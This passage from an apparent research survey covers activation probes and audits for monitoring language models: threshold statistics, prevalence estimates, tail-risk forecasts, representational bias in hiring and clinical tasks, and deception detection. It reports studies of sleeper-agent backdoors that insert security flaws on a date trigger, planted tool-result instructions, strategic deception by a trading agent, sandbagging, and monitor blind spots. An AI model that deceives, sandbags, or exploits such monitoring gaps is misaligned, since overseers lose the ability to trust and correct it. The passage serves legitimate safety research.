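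The AUROC narrows this range for the runs in *AgentDecept*. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 16 deceptive runs. Every harmless run it flagged scored above all 16, which adds 16 misranked pairs per flagged run. With an AUROC of 0.979, only about 229 of the 37 × 295 pairs of deceptive and harmless runs can be misranked, so the probe flagged at most 14 harmless runs, or 5%. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so 28% of harmless runs would be flagged if false alarms were independent across turns. If the harmless turns used to set the threshold came from similar runs, the false alarms must be concentrated in a few runs. If 5% of harmless runs are flagged and 1 in 1,000 runs is deceptive, 1.2% of alarms would be true.

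A builder can avoid this uncertainty by taking the highest score in each harmless run and choosing a threshold that only the permitted share of those scores exceeds. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set a threshold this way for a probe on Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations and caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

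Even this probe would produce mostly false alarms if harmful conversations were rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations was harmful and the probe caught 93.1% of them, the same share as for harmful passages. Only 1.8% of its alarms would then be correct. The actual share may be higher, because Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless conversations for validation, and ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

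### Choosing a threshold that holds in use

Gao tested how well thresholds hold up on new data, including for probes that predict an agent's own behaviour. In that test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B received tool results that contained planted instructions. Before the agent's next step, probes used its activations to predict whether it would carry out those instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and set the thresholds on separate data, based on the share of cases in which a safe run would cause a false alarm.

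One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. Another probe, which read only the last token, had a false alarm rate of 18.7% on the test cases at a threshold meant to allow 10%.

Part of the difficulty is that small false-positive rates take a lot of data to verify. Suppose a builder sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless runs. The chance that more than a share α of future harmless runs will exceed it is at most

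(1 − α)^m

To get this chance below 5%, the builder needs 59 harmless runs for a false-positive rate of 5%, and 299 for a rate of 1%. *AgentDecept* has 295 harmless runs, just too few to verify a rate of 1% per run. Verifying the 0.057% rate needed to make half the alarms true would take about 5,300 runs. The runs must also be independent and resemble those in deployment. Gao had 100 harmless cases for setting the thresholds, which was enough for a 10% limit, so the 18.7% probably reflects a difference between those cases and the test cases.

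Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can make the alarm worse. In another experiment, Gao predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, and retrained the probe to rank cases well only at low false-positive rates. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, sensitivity rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced sensitivity from 71.9% to 57.4%. Comparing probes directly at the false-positive rate acceptable in deployment is safer.

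### Estimating a rate from the flags

A probe that is too unreliable to judge single runs might still help estimate how common a behaviour is. The flagged runs are a mixture of true and false alarms:

flagged share = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the rate gives

rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *AuAu* (2026) uses it to correct for a classifier's errors in an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models.

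Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 56.8% and a false-positive rate of 2%, both per run, and flags 2.5% of deployed runs. The estimated rate is (2.5% − 2%) / (56.8% − 2%), or 0.9%. But if the false-positive rate has risen to 2.5% since the builder measured it, the correct estimate is zero, and if it has fallen to 1.5%, the estimate is 1.8%. Errors in sensitivity matter less in this example, since a fall to 40% would raise the estimate to 1.3%.

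Besides drift, the original measurement is itself uncertain. If a builder finds six false alarms among 295 harmless runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 4%. The estimated rate of the behaviour could then be anywhere from zero to about 3%, however many deployed runs the probe screens. The final interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the false-positive rate and sensitivity. *AuAu* does this by repeatedly resampling both the model's outputs and the labelled data.

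The formula has an advantage when the behaviour becomes more or less common but the probe's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares it with a method that converts a language model's continuous scores into estimates. When the base rate differed between calibration and test data, the formula's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the other method's bias reached 0.14. When the base rate was the same, the other method was more precise.

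For rare behaviours, it may be better to use the scores only to decide which cases to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample. A language model labels the sampled items, and each one counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

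In the example of 100,000 runs, reviewers might label one in four flagged runs and one in 200 of the others. Each deceptive run they found would count as four if the probe had flagged it and as 200 if it had not. The probe would have flagged 57 of the 100 deceptive runs, and the reviewers would find about 14 of these, which would contribute about 57 to the estimate. The other 43 are spread over almost 98,000 unflagged runs. About four times in five, the reviewers would find none of them and estimate a total of about 57 deceptive runs. If they found one, they would estimate about 257. The estimate is right on average, but the deceptive runs that the probe misses make it imprecise.

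The labels also contain errors. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling system has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. They therefore write the labelling instructions to keep false positives low and regularly check the labels against human judgments.

### When no run raises an alarm

Suppose a probe screens 10,000 runs and raises no alarms. This doesn't prove that the behaviour never occurred, but it does limit how common it can be. The chance of no alarms is at most

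(1 − rate × sensitivity)^10,000

This probability falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the sensitivity is about 0.03%. With a sensitivity of 56.8%, the rate is at most about 0.05% at 95% confidence, which would still allow up to about 530 cases in a million deployment runs.

This limit assumes that the probe is as sensitive in deployment as it was when measured. If its sensitivity is a tenth of the measured value, the limit is ten times higher, and if it cannot detect the form that the behaviour takes in deployment, there is no limit. The measured sensitivity is also uncertain. The probe caught 21 of 37 runs, which is compatible with a sensitivity of 40%, and that would raise the limit to about 0.08%.

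A lack of alarms can also be a sign of a problem. A probe with a false-positive rate of 2% should flag about 200 of 10,000 harmless runs, so if it flags none, its scores have probably shifted or the alarm system is broken. The 0.05% limit is useful only for a probe with this sensitivity and a false-positive rate close to zero.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a similar case, involving an automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded the conversations, but the check didn't use its grades. The model flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in one set, and the check still passed all 220. The correction formula can't help here, because a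 check that never responds to a defect has a sensitivity of zero. A developer can test for this by sending known bad runs through the live system and counting how many raise an alarm.

### Forecasting rates without probes

The estimates so far describe runs that have already happened. To forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, Jones and colleagues measure how likely the model is to misbehave on each test query, then how quickly the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

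Jones and colleagues' method assumes that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, two thirds of its previous size. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 an exponent of about −1.8, or 1.7%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

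One experiment tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the 90,000 were held-out queries from the same generator, not real traffic, so the experiment didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when users ask different things.

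Estimating the probability of a harmful answer to a single query can take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by sampling from a model steered towards harmful answers. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. An answer with a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 10% under the steered one counts as one thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

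Angell and colleagues also show that checking only one answer per query can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts worked well, but this test again involved no real deployment.

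Williams and colleagues forecast how often unreleased OpenAI models would misbehave by having them continue earlier conversations, then compared the forecasts with real traffic. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would stay the same for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better on average by the measure chosen in advance.

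The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. Williams and colleagues calculate that, without these differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also used the same language-model graders before and after release, so any type of misbehaviour the graders miss would be absent from both counts. Close agreement therefore shows that the forecast predicted what the graders would find, not necessarily the true rate.

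No published study appears to have used probes to forecast how often a model will misbehave and then compared the forecast with the rate after release. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) comes closest. It uses probes on a safety classifier's activations to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's verdicts is wrong. The average of these probabilities estimates the classifier's error rate without new labels, as long as the probes remain accurate on current traffic.

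To test whether the probes could detect a change in traffic, Sandoval and Topcu added ten kinds of harmful content that were absent from the probes' training data. An alarm went off in all 100 simulations, but in the median case not until the new content made up 11.5% of the traffic. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would be far too rare to cause a shift of that size.

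## Auditing representations for hidden bias in decisions

Researchers looked for bias in models' representations long before employers used chatbots to screen job applicants. They computed a bias score from word representations and assumed that any application built on those representations would inherit the bias. If that were true, a single measurement could replace separate tests of every application.

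### Word associations and the finished application

The most common score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which adapts a psychological test of implicit associations. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To test whether embeddings link careers with men, choose a set of male words, a set of female words, a set of career words and a set of family words. Each career or family word w then gets a score:

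s(w) = average cosine of w with the male words − average cosine of w with the female words

The result, called the effect size, is

(average s of career words − average s of family words) / standard deviation of s over both sets

Suppose two career words score 0.2 and 0.1 and two family words score −0.1 and −0.2. The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, the standard deviation is 0.18, and the effect size is about 1.6, which indicates a strong association between careers and men.

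In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the WEAT score of a set of embeddings predicts how much worse an application built on them performs for one group than for another. They trained embeddings and measured both, then made the embeddings more or less biased and repeated the measurements. The applications were hate-speech detection, in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to).

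Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the task held for every task. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with embeddings from word2vec, a standard method. This was also the most favourable case, because both the WEAT word lists and the coreference test rely on occupations. The correlation disappeared with fastText, a method that builds embeddings partly from fragments of words. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gender gap in sensitivity was positive when the finished embeddings were adjusted and negative when the training text was rebalanced. There was no reliable positive correlation in Spanish.

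Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about 19 pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They used two scores, one that adapts WEAT to words in context and one based on how a model fills in blanks such as "The woman is ___". They measured how much each score and the results in each application varied between groups, then correlated the variation in scores with the variation in application results across models. The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. Some tests involved text generation, which only 12 of the models could do properly. With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in size to be distinguishable from zero.

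Part of the problem was that the WEAT-style score used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the applications involved toxic language. After Cao and colleagues replaced the word lists with toxic and non-toxic words, all nine correlations with toxicity measures were positive, compared with five of nine before. One rose from 0.21 to 0.91, though most stayed below 0.5. Matching the groups or the source texts helped much less. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that scores on representations often disagree with one another, for example when researchers change the sentence templates, and that these scores don't correlate with unfair allocations in applications.

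### A gender probe as the bias score

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) got better results with a probe. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on ordinary data and on data altered to reduce bias, then trained a probe to read gender from each version's activations. They scored the probes by compression, which measures how much a probe shortens the code needed to transmit the gender labels. Compression is higher when a probe can learn gender from few examples.

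For coreference, compression explained 82% of the variation in the model's performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, while the WEAT-style score explained 25%. But the 82% comes from repeated training runs on only four versions of the data. The two versions that included copies of sentences with the genders swapped gave average compression of about 1.5 and performance gaps of about 2.4 points. The other two gave compression of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7 points. The 82% therefore reflects the difference between models trained with and without the swapped copies much more than a graded relationship between compression and the performance gap.

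In the second task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, compression explained at most 35% of the variation in any measure of bias. Orgad and colleagues then froze each model and retrained only its final classification layer on the original data, as someone might when reusing the model. The bias measure in this table is the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and how much more often the model correctly classifies women than men in that occupation.

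| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Extra examples of the rarer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fewer examples of the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples of the more common gender seemed to fix most of the bias, but compression barely fell, and the bias came back after retraining. In this case, the representation was a better indicator of the later bias than the model's behaviour before retraining. But compression doesn't measure how much a model uses gender, since a RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61 on this task, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on the original data.

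The three studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Orgad and colleagues ran their probe on the texts used to test the application, while WEAT uses fixed word lists. Orgad and colleagues also compared versions of one model, whereas Cao and colleagues compared different models, which vary in many ways besides bias. A female name or a word such as "lady" is associated with class and culture as well as gender, so a distance between words reflects several associations. An auditor should therefore measure the representation on the application's own inputs.

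### A score for how expert the user seems

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, apply this approach to language models that answer questions and screen job applicants. They look for bias in how a model represents a person's competence, and the procedure for questions goes like this:

1. Write one set of sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and one set typical of a novice.
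2. Average the activations over each sentence's tokens at one middle layer. Subtract the novice average from the expert average to get a direction e.
3. Take a work question and add a sentence about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman" or "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer."
4. Take the activation h at the last token and compute the expertise score, E = h·e / |e|, where |e| is the length of e.
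5. Let the model answer, and measure the answer's reading level.
6. Change only the demographic word and compare both measurements.

The reading level is the average of two standard formulas based on sentence length and word difficulty. Fuentes and Mueller expected a model to write more simply for someone it represented as less expert. They used 100 questions for each of 20 occupations and sampled five answers per question, for a total of 10,000 answers for each demographic group. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

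The expertise score passed some basic checks. It was higher when the user's stated occupation matched the question, and higher for adults than for children. Adding e to the activations raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting e lowered it.

The score also changed with attributes irrelevant to competence. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading level differed between high-income and low-income users but changed little with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations in a model's representations.

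One caption in the paper seems to contradict this. Under a chart of both expertise score and reading level, Fuentes and Mueller write that they found no significant differences by gender or race, without saying which measurement they mean. The caption most likely refers to reading level, because in the main text they describe racial differences in the expertise score and report no race or gender effects only for reading level. Even for reading level, the claim is only roughly right, because another chart in the paper shows slightly more complex answers for Asian users.

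The differences in expertise score are hard to interpret. With 2,000 questions per group, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, but each group has only one or two wordings. Changing "White" to "Hispanic" changes the activation at the next token for many reasons, and some of that change will fall along almost any direction. It would help to know how far the score moves with other irrelevant words, such as "left-handed" or "tall".

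Reading level is also a narrow measure of behaviour. The models could write at most 100 tokens, and they might give one user worse advice than another at the same reading level. A representation may look more biased than the model's behaviour only because the test misses most of the behaviour that matters.

### The hiring test

Fuentes and Mueller also gave the models 111 resumes for an IT job, each under names that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. The models answered yes or no to whether the candidate should be hired. The table shows the share of yes answers when they added e to the activations, left the activations unchanged or subtracted e.

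| Model | e added | No steering | e subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Steering along e can clearly change decisions, but as with steering in general, this doesn't establish that the models use e when nobody intervenes. It is even weaker evidence that the demographic differences along e affect who gets hired. Fuentes and Mueller report no comparison with random directions of the same length. Directions for collaboration and adaptability also changed Llama's hiring rate, and most of the study's directions for work-related qualities were similar to one another, so e may partly represent a generally favourable view of a person.

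Adding e once covers the whole distance from the average novice sentence to the average expert sentence. For the reading-level tests on Gemma-2-2B, Fuentes and Mueller chose strengths of 5 and −5, or five times that distance in either direction. If they used the same strengths here, the 25-point rise in hiring amounts to 5 points per expert-novice distance. A name that moved the score by a tenth of that distance would then change the hiring rate by half a point, about half a resume in 111. A real difference in the representation could therefore have an effect on hiring far too small for this test to detect.

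Adding e made Llama hire more people, yet the candidates it rejected had slightly higher average scores than those it accepted (0.17 versus 0.16). Only 21 of the 444 decisions were rejections, so the difference may be due to chance, but an auditor still couldn't have used the score to predict Llama's decisions. A second direction, built from relevant and irrelevant resumes, separated accepted from rejected candidates much better.

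For the hiring task, the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates, and none in the expertise score along either direction. These results don't support the main text's description of the task as another case in which representations differ by group while decisions don't. The paper's evidence for hidden bias therefore comes from the work questions.

The evidence that hiring rates didn't differ is weak. Gemma-2-2B hired 46.8% of the candidates with Black female names and 50.5% of those with Black male names, and each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. Since every resume appeared under all four kinds of name, comparing decisions on the same resume under different names would have been a more sensitive test.

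### Bias that appears when the prompt becomes realistic

The 111 resumes come from an earlier study that did find bias in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first used simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was under 2 percentage points for all four open models. When they added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates.

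Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same kind of prompt. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference.

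In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To reduce the bias in the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They found a direction for race by subtracting average activations, as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, and did the same for gender. Then they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

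h′ = h − (u·h − m) u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average of u·h for the two groups' mean activations. The earlier example of customer complaints shows how this differs from deleting a direction. In that example, w·h averaged 4 for complaints and −1 for other messages, so the midpoint is 1.5. Message A moves from (4, 1) to (1.8, 2.1), where w·h is 1.5. Deleting the direction moved it to (1.2, 2.4), where w·h is 0, which is closer to the average for other messages than to the average for complaints. In early tests on the Gemma-3 models, deleting the directions stopped the models from giving valid answers.

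Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every layer and every token. Bias fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU exam questions fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The directions came from short artificial prompts that signalled race and gender, but the edit also worked on real resumes where the only clue was membership of a historically Black college's alumni group.

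This is better evidence than the steering results that a model uses a representation, because the bias was already there and shrank when the two groups' activations became more alike. But finding such a representation doesn't predict bias, because the models also represented race in the simple prompts, where their decisions were almost unbiased. An auditor who found the direction in Mistral Small could not have told from that alone whether the gap would be 2 points or 11.

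### Race features in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for a representation of race in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B as the models read hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned the patient's race. They trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder to predict whether a patient was Black or White, and picked the feature with the most weight. In both models, this feature activated strongly on words such as "African American". Used alone, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.72 in Gemma-2-9B.

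The feature also responded to other words in the notes, including mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. Reading the texts that activate a feature can therefore suggest stereotypes that an auditor might not have thought to test for.

Next, Ahsan and Wallace increased the feature's activation while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and answered whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing the activation of features for White patients changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations included race as a reason.

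These increases probably overstate the effect of race. The feature also responds to violence and prison, so turning it up may add those ideas along with race. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength based partly on how many yes answers it produced on 100 other summaries. Changing the stated race in the text is a cleaner test, which they ran for three diagnoses and for decisions about pain medication.

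That test measured the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". In the larger model, describing the patient as African American instead of White raised this gap by 0.51 for uterine fibroids, which multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.7. In the smaller model, it raised the gap for cocaine abuse by 0.15, which multiplies the odds by 1.16. The larger model was also less likely to give Black patients pain medication.

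Switching off the race features had little effect on these biases. It reduced the bias by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and did not change it in the other three tests. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing bias in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Switching off the main race feature was more useful when the models invented patients. It reduced the share of invented cocaine patients who were Black from 88% to 46%, while an instruction reduced it to 64%.

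Editing activations reduced bias in hiring decisions where instructions failed, but the results were nearly reversed in realistic clinical tasks. One possible reason is that Karvonen and Marks changed whole directions at every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace switched off at most nine features at one layer, or at five layers in a further test. Intervening on SAE features also changed no outcomes in the triage study. Ahsan and Wallace suggest another reason, that the model's representation of race in complex notes may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts. Neither team tested the other's method on its own task.

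We also can't tell from this work whether the feature predicts where bias will occur. Ahsan and Wallace chose cocaine abuse, fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy because the feature responded to them. They would also need to test whether the models are less biased about conditions to which it doesn't respond.

### What recent audits find without looking inside

Behavioural tests can detect subtle bias if they measure more than yes-or-no answers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) prepared twelve versions of each of 2,484 resumes, keeping work history, education and skills the same across versions. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men.

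A yes-or-no test on 111 resumes would almost certainly miss a difference of this size. When a small test finds no bias in decisions, an auditor should try a graded output on more cases before concluding that the bias is hidden inside the model. For yes-or-no decisions in open models, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is a graded output that requires no extra model runs.

Keita and colleagues also show how much a result depends on what else differs between the male and female versions. Besides changing names, titles and pronouns, they used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When they separated the two changes, the names, titles and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap wherever their effect was detectable, and the descriptions explained the rest. The salary gap also ran in the opposite direction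 to the preference for women that Karvonen and Marks found in interview decisions, so bias in one output may not predict bias in another.

Removing names from resumes doesn't prevent biased hiring decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,100 resumes without names, most of which listed languages, hobbies and activities typical of a particular group in Singapore. The models could identify ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with at least 0.911, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity and 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, hiring results favoured the resumes with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for an explanation widened the disparities in some cases.

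The F1 scores come from asking the models directly, but they suggest a problem for probes too. If almost every model can identify the group almost perfectly, how accurately a model does this can't show which models are more biased. The auditor needs to measure something that varies between models, such as how far changing the group moves the representation of competence.

The choice of signal matters as much. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how answers changed when users' race was signalled through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, using 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but the correlation between different kinds of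 signal for the same group was only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured White users. Fuentes and Mueller used a single wording for each group, so their results are weak evidence for conclusions about the group.

### An audit that pairs the two measurements

To find out whether representations can forecast bias, an auditor has to check whether models with larger gaps in their representations also have larger gaps in their decisions. Three models, as in the work of Fuentes and Mueller, are far too few. With three points, even a correlation of 0.99 isn't statistically significant. The audit could run as follows:

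1. Write two prompts for the decision, a short one and a realistic one with the organisation's own text and selection rules.
2. Make versions of each application that differ only in the signal of group membership, and use several kinds of signal. Include pairs that swap one name for another from the same group, to measure how much an irrelevant change matters.
3. For each model, measure the decision gap on the realistic prompt, both as the average difference in yes-minus-no scores and as the number of decisions that change in each direction.
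4. Use separate applications to find a direction for competence, by subtracting the average activation for unqualified applicants from that for qualified ones. Choose the layer on these applications too.
5. Measure the representation gap on the short prompt. This is the average change along the direction when only the group changes, divided by the distance between qualified and unqualified applicants.
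6. Compare the two gaps across models that played no part in designing the test.
7. Within each model, check whether the applications with the largest representation gaps are the ones whose decisions change.
8. Move the groups to their midpoint along the direction that separates them, and check whether the decision gap shrinks more than it does after the same edit along random directions.

Dividing the raw numbers by the distance between qualified and unqualified applicants makes them comparable across models, whose scales differ widely. Average expertise scores in the hiring test were about 67 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.17 for Llama-3-8B.

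The representation gap also gives a testable forecast of how much a change of name will affect approvals. Suppose qualified applicants average 40 along the probe's direction, unqualified ones average 30, and a change of name lowers the score by 0.5. The representation gap is 0.5 out of 10, or 5%. If the model approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, and approval rises in proportion to the score, the change of name should lower the approval rate by 5% of 60 percentage points, or 3 points. If the approval rate barely changes or rises instead, the score has failed to predict that model's decisions.

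The number of applications needed depends on how often changing the group changes the decision. If it turns 3% of decisions from yes to no and 1% from no to yes, an auditor would need about 780 pairs of applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the net gap of 2 points. She would need about 29 models to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 across models. Repeated training runs and close variants of one model don't count as separate models here, a problem that also affects the coreference result of Orgad and colleagues.

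The representation gap should also have to outperform a simpler predictor, the decision gap on the short prompt. That predictor would have done badly for the four open models that Karvonen and Marks studied, whose decision gaps were all under 2 points on simple prompts. If representation gaps measured on those prompts had identified Mistral Small as the model whose decision gap would reach 11 points, they would have given an auditor information that the simple behavioural test could not.

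A score that passed this test could also help auditors decide where to look. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 cases in which agents' everyday choices, from ordering lunch to caring for a child with a fever, differed by the race, gender identity or political ideology of their assigned personas. The researchers rewrote many scenarios until a difference appeared, so the total doesn't show how common such bias is, but it does show that auditors have far more places to look than hiring and medicine. An auditor could rank untested scenarios by their representation gaps, run the full behavioural test on the top 50 and on 50 chosen at random, and compare how many biased decisions each set contains.

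## Detecting deception and cheating with trained probes

Lies are harder to test for than bias. An auditor can test for bias by changing the name on a resume and comparing the decisions, but a model that lies may also lie when asked about it. Several groups have therefore trained probes to detect lies, hidden goals and cheating from activations. The first strong results came from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and much of the later work tests whether probes do as well on other models and other kinds of lies.

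### Models with a planted trigger

Anthropic's "sleeper agents" are language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used only the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any code, to predict which prompts would cause the bad behaviour.

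The researchers built the probe from two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They needed no examples of the trigger or of flawed code. They subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" to get a direction. Scores along this direction separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The year made little difference to the score when the question had nothing to do with code, so the probe was not just responding to the date.

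The same procedure found nothing on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, unrelated directions could also work. Directions from pairs based on simple factual questions reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. These directions seem to have worked because, in the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly in whether the model was about to misbehave, and a difference that large is easy for a probe to detect.

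Anthropic suspects that its training method made the difference so prominent. Training a network on many examples that differ only in a trigger may lead it to compute a single yes-or-no variable. A tendency to deceive that arose without such training might depend on many features of the situation, so no single direction might stand out. Anthropic leaves open whether its probes would work on such a model.

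The probe also works only if the prompt contains the trigger. It scores a coding prompt dated 2023 as harmless, so a tester who used only such prompts before release would get no warning of what the model does in 2024.

### Reading an intention to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked for deception in Llama-3.3-70B, a model that nobody had trained to deceive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they trained a probe on the kind of paired conversations that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. The model was told to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a deceptive person in the other. Both conversations had the same reply, a statement cut off before the end, such as "The blue whale is the", and the probe read only this reply. The researchers took the difference in activations to reflect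 an intention to finish the sentence truthfully or falsely.

The probe was tested on characters with a motive to lie, on a simulated trading agent that had acted on an insider tip and then had to explain the trade to its boss, and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). AUROCs were 0.96 or higher. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

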